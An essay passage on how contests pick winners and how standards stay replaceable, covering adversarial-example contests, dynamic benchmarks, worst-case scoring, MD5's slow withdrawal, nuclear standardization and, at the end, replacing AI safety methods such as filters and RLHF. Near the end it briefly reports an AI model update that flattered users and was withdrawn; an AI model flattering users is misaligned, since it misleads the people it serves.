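Entrants can prepare for a fixed set of attacks, even without meaning to. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a contest with no end date, in which attackers would respond to each new defence. A defence is a program that labels a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers get its full code and may submit any picture, not just one with small pixel changes. If human judges unanimously agree that the picture clearly shows a bird and the program confidently calls it a bicycle, the defence loses. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money, and attackers compete for the other half.

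A program that always abstained would never make a mistake, so each defence must also correctly label at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary pictures. It must withstand every previously submitted attack as well, which stops people from re-entering a broken idea.

The proposal has no results from the main contest, which Brown and colleagues planned to open only after defences had conclusively beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Judging would be slow because people have to look at every attack picture. Surviving for 90 days also means little if few people tried to break the defence, and even SIKE, which was eventually broken, survived for more than a decade.

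The best evidence for this approach still comes from NIST's post-quantum contest, where public attacks eliminated many entries.

In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, a team could get credit for repairing a flaw only if its own system had found an input that triggered it. This put systems that were better at repairs at a disadvantage. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the triggering inputs from all the teams. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that they also checked the repairs by hand afterwards.

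The hand checks were worthwhile because automatic tests missed many wrong repairs. Zhang and colleagues ran two existing repair tools on the same flaws. Of the repairs that passed every automatic test, 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Some only hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of steps. In the contest, about 16% of the winning team's repairs and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong.

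### Can a test keep getting harder?

Attacks can also become part of the training data. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for questions that the current model gets wrong, the organisers add those questions to the data, and developers train a new model. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform for this and presents the approach as an alternative to fixed benchmarks that models eventually master.

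Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that progress can stall after three rounds. Suppose developers can always train a model that is wrong on at most 1% of the data they receive, and the original data resemble real use. The process then works like this:

1. The first model is wrong on 1% of cases.
2. The organisers make a new dataset, half of it original data and half the first model's mistakes. The second model is wrong on at most 1% of this mixture, so it repeats at most 2% of those mistakes. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.02% of cases.
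3. Developers train a third model on equal parts of the original data, the first model's mistakes and the second model's mistakes. The three models then vote. The vote is wrong only when at least two models are, which happens in at most 0.11% of cases.

In general, three rounds reduce an error of ε to a constant times ε². Further rounds may not help much, because each one adds a batch of mistakes and so makes every older batch a smaller share of the data. After 100 rounds, a new model could fail on an entire old batch and still be wrong on less than 1% of the total. Shirali and colleagues proved that, in bad cases, the error stays above ε²/8 no matter how many rounds there are. In their simulations on a set of images and a set of sentences, the error levelled off above zero even though a perfect model was possible.

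Disputed questions make the problem worse because no model can reliably match answers that are partly random, so those questions pile up in the data. A nested version repeats the three-round procedure three times. This reduces the error to a constant times ε³ but takes nine rounds of training.

The proof allows further improvement after three rounds, by a constant factor. The results in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) are compatible with this. Over 20 rounds, paid workers fooled the updated model less and less often, while their success against an unchanged model stayed about the same. Accuracy on separate test data began to level off only towards the end.

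Stalling is a much smaller problem for a contest that uses attackers as judges than for people who want attacks to produce better models, because attackers can reject a weak defence even if nobody builds a strong one.

### Scoring the worst condition

Suppose a contest tests two entries in four settings, such as four hospitals:

| Entry | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Mean | Worst |
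|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 94 | 93 | 50 | 83 | 50 |
| B | 84 | 83 | 82 | 79 | 82 | 79 |

A's mean is one point higher than B's, but its worst score is 29 points lower. The organisers could also combine the two measures, giving the worst score a weight of w and the mean a weight of 1 − w. A's total is then 83 − 33w and B's is 82 − 3w. B wins once w is above 1/30, so a small weight on the worst score is enough to change the winner.

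Which entry is better depends on the user. If the fourth setting makes up a share p of real use, A averages 94 − 44p and B averages 83 − 4p, so A has the higher average when p is below 27.5%. A is the better choice for a hospital that resembles one of the first three settings. B is safer for a buyer who doesn't know which setting to expect or couldn't tolerate a score of 50.

Noise affects the two rules differently. Suppose the scores in the table are the true ones, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of three points. B would beat A on the mean about 32% of the time by luck, but B's lead on the worst score is much too large for noise to reverse.

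The worst-score rule is less reliable in close cases. Suppose entry C's true score is 80 in every setting, while D's is 90 in three settings and 79 in the fourth. C should win by one point. But C has four chances of an unlucky result, so its lowest measured score will average about 77, while D's will average about 79. D would win about 71% of the time. Using nine times as many test cases would cut the noise from three points to one, but each entry would still win only about half the time. Adding settings would lower the worst measured score of a steady entry like C even further, to an average of about 74 with 20 settings at the original noise level.

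The Stanford competition makes a more modest change by giving every combination of AI system and benchmark equal weight. The organisers calculate a Brier score for each combination, then average the scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. If a program scored 0.10 on a combination with 900 answers and 0.30 on one with 100, pooling all the answers would give 0.12, but the equal average is 0.20. Poor results on a small benchmark therefore count as much as good results on a large one, though a program could still win despite one very bad result.

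The AI Cyber Challenge added up points and the Stanford competition averages scores, so neither tests whether a worst-score rule would pick better methods.

### Requiring a margin of safety

Organisers can set the pass mark higher than users need. Suppose users need a score of 70 and the noise is again three points. With a pass mark of 70, an entry whose true score is 68 would pass about 25% of the time. Raising the mark to 75 cuts that to 1%, but an entry whose true score is 76, which is good enough, would fail 37% of the time.

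This calculation covers only noise in the test. A margin must also allow for better attacks and changed conditions, which nobody can calculate in advance. Cryptographic standards have erred in both directions, with too short a key in DES and too high a security target in SHA-3.

Organisers can more easily favour a security margin if they know how much performance users need. Bernstein compares the choice to picking a runner to carry a message. A commander who knows the deadline can use any runner fast enough to meet it, but one who doesn't will want the winner of the last race. Similarly, a contest could set a minimum speed and then reward extra security instead of extra speed.

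Bernstein thinks users often overestimate the speed they need. The operators of the internet's root name servers, which help computers find web addresses, gave performance as their main reason for not encrypting their traffic. Bernstein calculates that encryption would take less than 6% of a cheap 2015 processor's time at normal load. He designed the encryption, so he is not a neutral judge, but a contest organiser could check the figure by running the software.

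### Having a second team run the winner

The Board of Longitude wanted other makers to copy Harrison's watch before it paid him in full. The AI Cyber Challenge asked less of its finalists, who had to publish their systems' code, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams more than half a year after publication. The winner, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and a cloud set-up that the organisers had shut down. Four other teams had released a version or a guide for running their systems on a single machine, but nobody could easily combine parts from different systems.

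Chin and colleagues then adapted Atlantis to run without the cloud. On eight open-source projects, it found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious. The winning method therefore worked beyond the contest, although the entry itself needed changes before it could run on a new project. Several of these researchers had been on the winning team, so outsiders have yet to show that they can do the same.

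A second run would also help to show whether a low score came from a weak method or an unlucky crash. Teams could not touch their systems once the contest began, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to stability. Three of the seven systems had severe problems, two of them probably because one large project filled their disks. A system that reliably applied existing techniques would have finished in the top three. Reliability matters to users, but a crash is weak evidence about whether the underlying technique is worth adopting.

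Rerunning just the winner's entry could cost up to $135,000, because each finalist had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The Stanford competition works on a smaller scale, with a limit of eight hours per run, and its organisers plan to rerun the methods that teams release.

### Declaring ties

Organisers should not name a single winner if the leading scores are too close to separate. When Blum and Hardt compared the top ten entries in the photo-quality contest, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first after a correction for multiple comparisons. They compared the entries' errors photo by photo, which detects smaller differences than comparing the totals, because leading entries tend to fail on the same photos.

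Forecasting contests have the same problem. In a tournament for AI forecasters in early 2026, the top ten had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The typical confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide, which is wider than the 5.7-point gap between first and tenth place.

The AI Cyber Challenge paid $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third, so a tie would have been awkward. The second-placed team scored 219.4 and the third-placed team, Theori, scored 210.7. Theori had been ahead until the organisers deducted points for inaccurate submissions. The contest ran only once, so nobody knows how often a repeat would produce the same order. The winner scored 392.8, which makes its first place much more convincing.

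When two entries tie, organisers can use another criterion to choose between them, although a tie doesn't prove that the entries are equally good, since a small test can miss a real difference. In the earlier example, A and B are too close to separate on the mean, so the organisers could choose B for its much better worst score. They should announce such a tie-break in advance, or the losing team will reasonably suspect them of picking a favourite.

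### Choosing several winners

The cipher contest eSTREAM could drop a broken winner because it had seven others. This is good evidence for choosing more than one winner, but it comes from a single contest. Having several winners also makes more work for users, since somebody must maintain and test each method.

Having several winners gives less protection if they share a weakness. The AI Cyber Challenge released seven systems with different strengths. Atlantis was best at finding flaws in programs written in C, Theori's system was best at finding them in Java, and another team's was best at judging whether reported flaws were real. But about 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. A weakness shared by those two companies' models could affect most of the seven systems, so organisers who want variety need to check what the entries depend on as well as who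 built them.

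## When should a winner become a standard, and how can it stay replaceable?

If a standards body waits to adopt a contest winner, researchers have more time to find flaws in it, but people keep using whatever it would replace. Another year of waiting makes sense if the extra testing is likely to prevent more damage than the delay causes. The case for waiting is weaker when users can quickly drop the method, because a flaw would then do less harm.

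### What two more years of testing are worth

Suppose researchers will eventually break 30% of all proposals in some field, including 20% of all proposals within three years and 25% within five. By Bernstein's formula for undiscovered flaws, a winner that is unbroken in year three has a 12.5% chance (10/80) of being breakable. If it is still unbroken in year five, the chance is 6.7% (5/75).

Suppose also that users lose 100 units if the standard is flawed and 2 units for each year of delay. Two more years of testing would prevent about 5.8 units of loss and add 4, so waiting is better. If users can replace the standard easily enough to halve the loss from a flawed standard, waiting prevents only 2.9 units, and early adoption is better.

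| | Adopt in year 3 | Adopt in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is breakable | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Expected cost if it is hard to replace | 12.5 | 6.7 + 4 = 10.7 |
| Expected cost if it is easy to replace | 6.3 | 3.3 + 4 = 7.3 |

In the table, the best choice costs 10.7 units without replaceability and 6.3 with it, so the ability to switch is worth up to about 4.4 units to users.

All these numbers are invented, and real organisers can't know how many proposals researchers will eventually break. But the decision depends more on how many proposals researchers will break in the next two years, which organisers can estimate from the recent rate. If the eventual share were 40%, the winner would be much riskier in both years (25% and 20%), but waiting would still save 5 units.

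The loss from a flaw also depends on when somebody finds it. Half of the 12.5% risk in year three is the chance that researchers break the winner by year five, when few people may have installed it. If such an early break causes a loss of only 40 units, adopting in year three has an expected loss of 8.8 units, which is lower than the expected loss from waiting, even when the standard is hard to replace.

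Encryption is an exception, because replacing a broken method doesn't protect messages that attackers have already recorded.

### Why users may agree too soon

Some flaws appear only in use, so a longer contest wouldn't reveal them. Somebody has to try the method, and *Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) explains why users may be reluctant to.

In Choi's model, two users choose between two incompatible technologies, and nobody knows how good either one is until somebody has used it. The users can agree on one at the start and be compatible immediately. Or they can each try a different one, and the user with the worse technology can then pay to switch.

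For example, suppose one user has technology A and another has B. B turns out to be worth 2 more than A, compatibility is worth 2 to each user, and switching costs 5. The user of A would gain only 4 by switching, so they stay with A. But the switch would also give the other user 2, so the total gain of 6 would exceed the cost. Users who foresee this problem agree on a standard at the start more often than is best for them as a group.

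The other user could persuade the user of A to switch by paying slightly more than 1, and would still gain. A sponsor that promises in advance to help with switching costs could therefore make people more willing to experiment. Choi also shows that experiments are worth more when the technologies' values are less closely related, which favours trying methods that work on different principles.

The model has only two users, and one period of use reveals everything about a technology, which a real trial may not do.

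### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a more general version of the timing problem. Early on, people can still change a technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

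Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to make decisions they could correct cheaply and to keep several options open. If nobody knows how much a correction would cost, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if it turns out to be a mistake. He identified four signs that a technology will be hard to correct: large units, long lead times, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

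The main drawback, as Genus and Stirling note, is losing economies of scale, because many small, flexible units may cost more to run than a few large ones.

Keeping options open can also spread scarce knowledge too thinly. Conesa (1998), in *Organizational Dynamics and the Evolutionary Dilemma between Diversity and Standardization*, discusses the National Aero-Space Plane, a 1980s American project to build an aircraft that could fly into orbit. Collingridge objected to the project's large sunk costs, and the economists Cohen, Edelman and Noll objected that it put the main companies into one team, which narrowed the range of designs. Conesa accepts that this raised the risk of missing the best design, but defends the single team because the companies first needed basic data and test facilities that none of them had.

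Running rival projects would also have required a way to compensate the losers and make everyone share their results. Contest organizers face the same problem if they want the runners-up to keep working after the winner is announced.

### Variety and standardization in nuclear power

David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, treat standardizing nuclear plants as a trade-off between two kinds of learning. An industry that builds several designs can find out which is best, but it gets less practice at building and running each one.

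The nuclear industry narrowed its choice of reactors quickly. Cowan and Foray (1995), in *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning*, report that experts discussed about 100 types at a 1955 conference in Geneva, but only about 12 three years later. The US Navy seriously considered two types for its submarines, tried each once, and then concentrated on one for the next decade. Cowan and Foray warn that standardizing too early can spread an inferior technology, but that waiting too long leaves more users with losing designs.

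American companies then built many variants of the light-water reactor, while France built fewer and put one utility, EDF, in charge of construction. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) compares the two countries. In the United States, the cost per unit of capacity rose about fourteenfold between a reactor finished in 1972 and one finished in 1989. In France, it rose less than threefold between 1980 and 2000. Experience significantly reduced costs only when the same firm built the same model again. Building fewer models at once also reduced costs by shortening construction times.

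The advantage continued after construction. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power* reports that American plants lost considerable operating performance, partly because their designs varied, while French plants benefited from standard designs.

But standardization explains only part of the cost difference. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) also blame rising labour and material costs in the United States and stricter regulation after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Costs also rose in France as it moved to larger, more complex reactors.

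These studies are good evidence that variety is expensive, but they don't show that France standardized the best design. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that innovation made reactors more expensive, and they suggest this is because much of it was meant to improve safety. An industry that sticks to one design to save money could miss such safety improvements.

David and Rothwell's trade-off suggests trying several designs first and standardizing later. Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied this idea to China, which was building eight reactors at four sites with suppliers from four countries. The variety came partly from how China had to finance the plants. Rothwell argued that it could still be a useful experiment if China tried to learn from it, which might mean running the plants before choosing a standard. Contest organizers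 could do the same by putting two or three winners into limited use before standardizing one.

### The slow withdrawal of MD5

MD5, a method for fingerprinting files, stayed in use long after researchers had found serious problems with it. *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) describes how the attacks improved, including those that find collisions, or pairs of different inputs with the same fingerprint.

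| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Ronald Rivest published MD5 |
| 1993 | Researchers described a weakness in its central component |
| 1996 | A researcher produced a collision in that component, using a starting value of his choice |
| 2004 | Researchers published the first collisions in the full MD5 |
| 2006 | A new attack found collisions in about a minute on a laptop |

Collisions are dangerous for website certificates, which browsers use to check a site's identity. A company called a certificate authority signs the fingerprint of each certificate. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same fingerprint, the authority may sign the harmless one, and the attacker can copy the signature to the other.

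In December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues used this trick and 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to create a fake certificate authority that could have vouched for any website (*MD5 considered harmful today*, 2008). According to Finney's summary (2008), six authorities were still using MD5 more than four years after the first collisions. Of 30,000 certificates the researchers had collected, about 9,000 relied on MD5, and one company, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of those.

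The other certificate authorities could not protect their customers by using a better hash function, because browsers accept certificates from any authority they trust. An attacker needed only one authority that still used MD5. As in Choi's model, each company paid its own switching costs while much of the benefit went to others. The makers of the Flame malware were still exploiting MD5 around 2010.

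In 2011 Turner and Chen wrote that MD5 was no longer acceptable for digital signatures. They considered removing HMAC-MD5, which mixes a secret key into the fingerprint, less urgent because the known attacks did not seem practical against it, but they told designers not to put it in new systems. This is a sensible way to withdraw a method, since it deals with the dangerous uses first and stops the others from spreading. However, the advice on signatures came seven years after the first collisions.

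### Tools for replacing a standard

An approved backup saves time when the main method fails, because nobody has to start a new contest. The backup should rest on a different basis from the main method, or the same discovery may break both. Cowan and Foray discuss a similar policy for technologies in general, that of supporting the ones that differ most from one another, since losing one of two near-copies matters little.

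NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM for this reason, although the HQC standard isn't finished. Even a finished backup is of limited use if nobody has installed it, but installing it in advance takes work and adds code that may contain bugs. The standards body also has to keep experts interested in attacking the backup.

A hybrid uses two methods at once. Two computers can agree on a secret with each method and then combine the two secrets into a single key, so an attacker must break both methods. If each method has a 12.5% chance of being breakable and the risks are independent, the chance that both are breakable is 1.6%. But if there is a 4% chance that a single discovery would break both, the hybrid's risk is at least 4%.

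Unlike a backup, the kind of hybrid that CIRG recommends also protects messages that attackers are recording now.

The amount of data a hybrid adds depends on the second method. X25519, a widely used older method, adds a key of only 32 bytes, but a quantum computer could break it. According to Bernstein, Frodo, the more cautious lattice method that NIST put off standardizing, needs a 9,616-byte key and a 9,720-byte reply. Hybrids can also make a system less reliable, because both parts have to work. If each part independently fails to connect once in 1,000 attempts, the hybrid fails about twice in 1,000. A programmer who lets a connection continue when only one part succeeds removes the hybrid's protection.

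Engineers can also make methods interchangeable by designing the rest of the system to request "a signature" rather than a particular algorithm. This is hard to do throughout a system. The transition report by Moody and colleagues covers network protocols, software libraries, hardware, certificate systems and applications, and a method built into any of these can delay a change. Designers also have to leave room for larger successors, since a field sized for an ML-DSA signature is too small for an SLH-DSA one.

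Flexibility creates a new way to attack the system. If two computers negotiate which method to use, an attacker who can alter their messages may trick them into choosing the weakest one they both support. Engineers therefore have to protect the negotiation and remove old methods, even though removing them will cut off some old equipment. Each extra option also adds combinations to test, and a system with three replaceable parts and four choices for each has 64.

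A review date makes somebody reconsider a standard before a crisis, but it doesn't ensure a good decision. For example, the US government reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993, although critics had objected to its short key from the beginning. A stronger rule would end a standard automatically unless the standards body publishes new evidence for keeping it. But that could force people to give up a sound method because a committee was late, and companies may hesitate to invest in a method that could soon expire.

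Rewards for finding flaws can continue after the contest ends, when researchers would otherwise move on to newer problems. The Claude attack that eliminated HAWK cost about $100,000 in computing, so a serious search can be cheap compared with replacing a widely used standard. However, someone has to check the reports, and many may be wrong. Rewards also do little good if users can't act on the results, and publishing an attack before users can switch methods may help criminals.

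### Safety methods trained into a model

These tools are easiest to apply to AI safeguards that are separate from the model. A company can replace a request filter without changing the model, and it can first compare the old and new filters by running both on the same requests.

A method such as RLHF is harder to replace because it changes the model's parameters, so a developer can't just remove it. The developer can return to a copy saved before that training and train it differently, or add more training and hope it overrides the old behaviour. Either way, the developer has to repeat the safety tests, since the new training may have changed something else.

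A leading AI model shows all four of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility. It is a single huge system, and training it takes months, a great deal of money and specialised data centres. Safety training is usually a much smaller job than training the whole model, though, so developers may be able to redo only that part. It is encouraging that Chen and colleagues' agents used short training runs on small models, but they did not test replacing an established safety method in a large commercial product.

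An earlier version of a model can serve as a backup, as it did when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. This works only if the earlier version lacks the flaw. To recover from an older mistake, a developer would need a copy from before the faulty training, along with the data and software to resume training from it.

Hybrids carry over less well. A company could train two models with different safety methods and allow an action only if it passes both. This would roughly double the computation, and if each model wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, together they could block up to 2%. Two models trained on similar data may also make the same mistake, and there is no mathematical argument comparable to those in cryptography that they won't.

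Review dates suit AI unusually well because developers replace their models often. They could compare the current safety method with its rivals before each release, when they have to train and test a model anyway. But a new model can inherit a flaw if it learns from an old model's answers. And once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't recall the downloaded copies.

Rewards for finding flaws are useful for trained-in methods too, but fixing a flaw may take much longer than finding it. A filter can sometimes block a newly found attack while the developer retrains the model. Regulators should therefore want a longer trial before requiring a particular training method than before requiring a particular filter. If the training method proved flawed, every company that followed the rule would have to retrain and retest its models.
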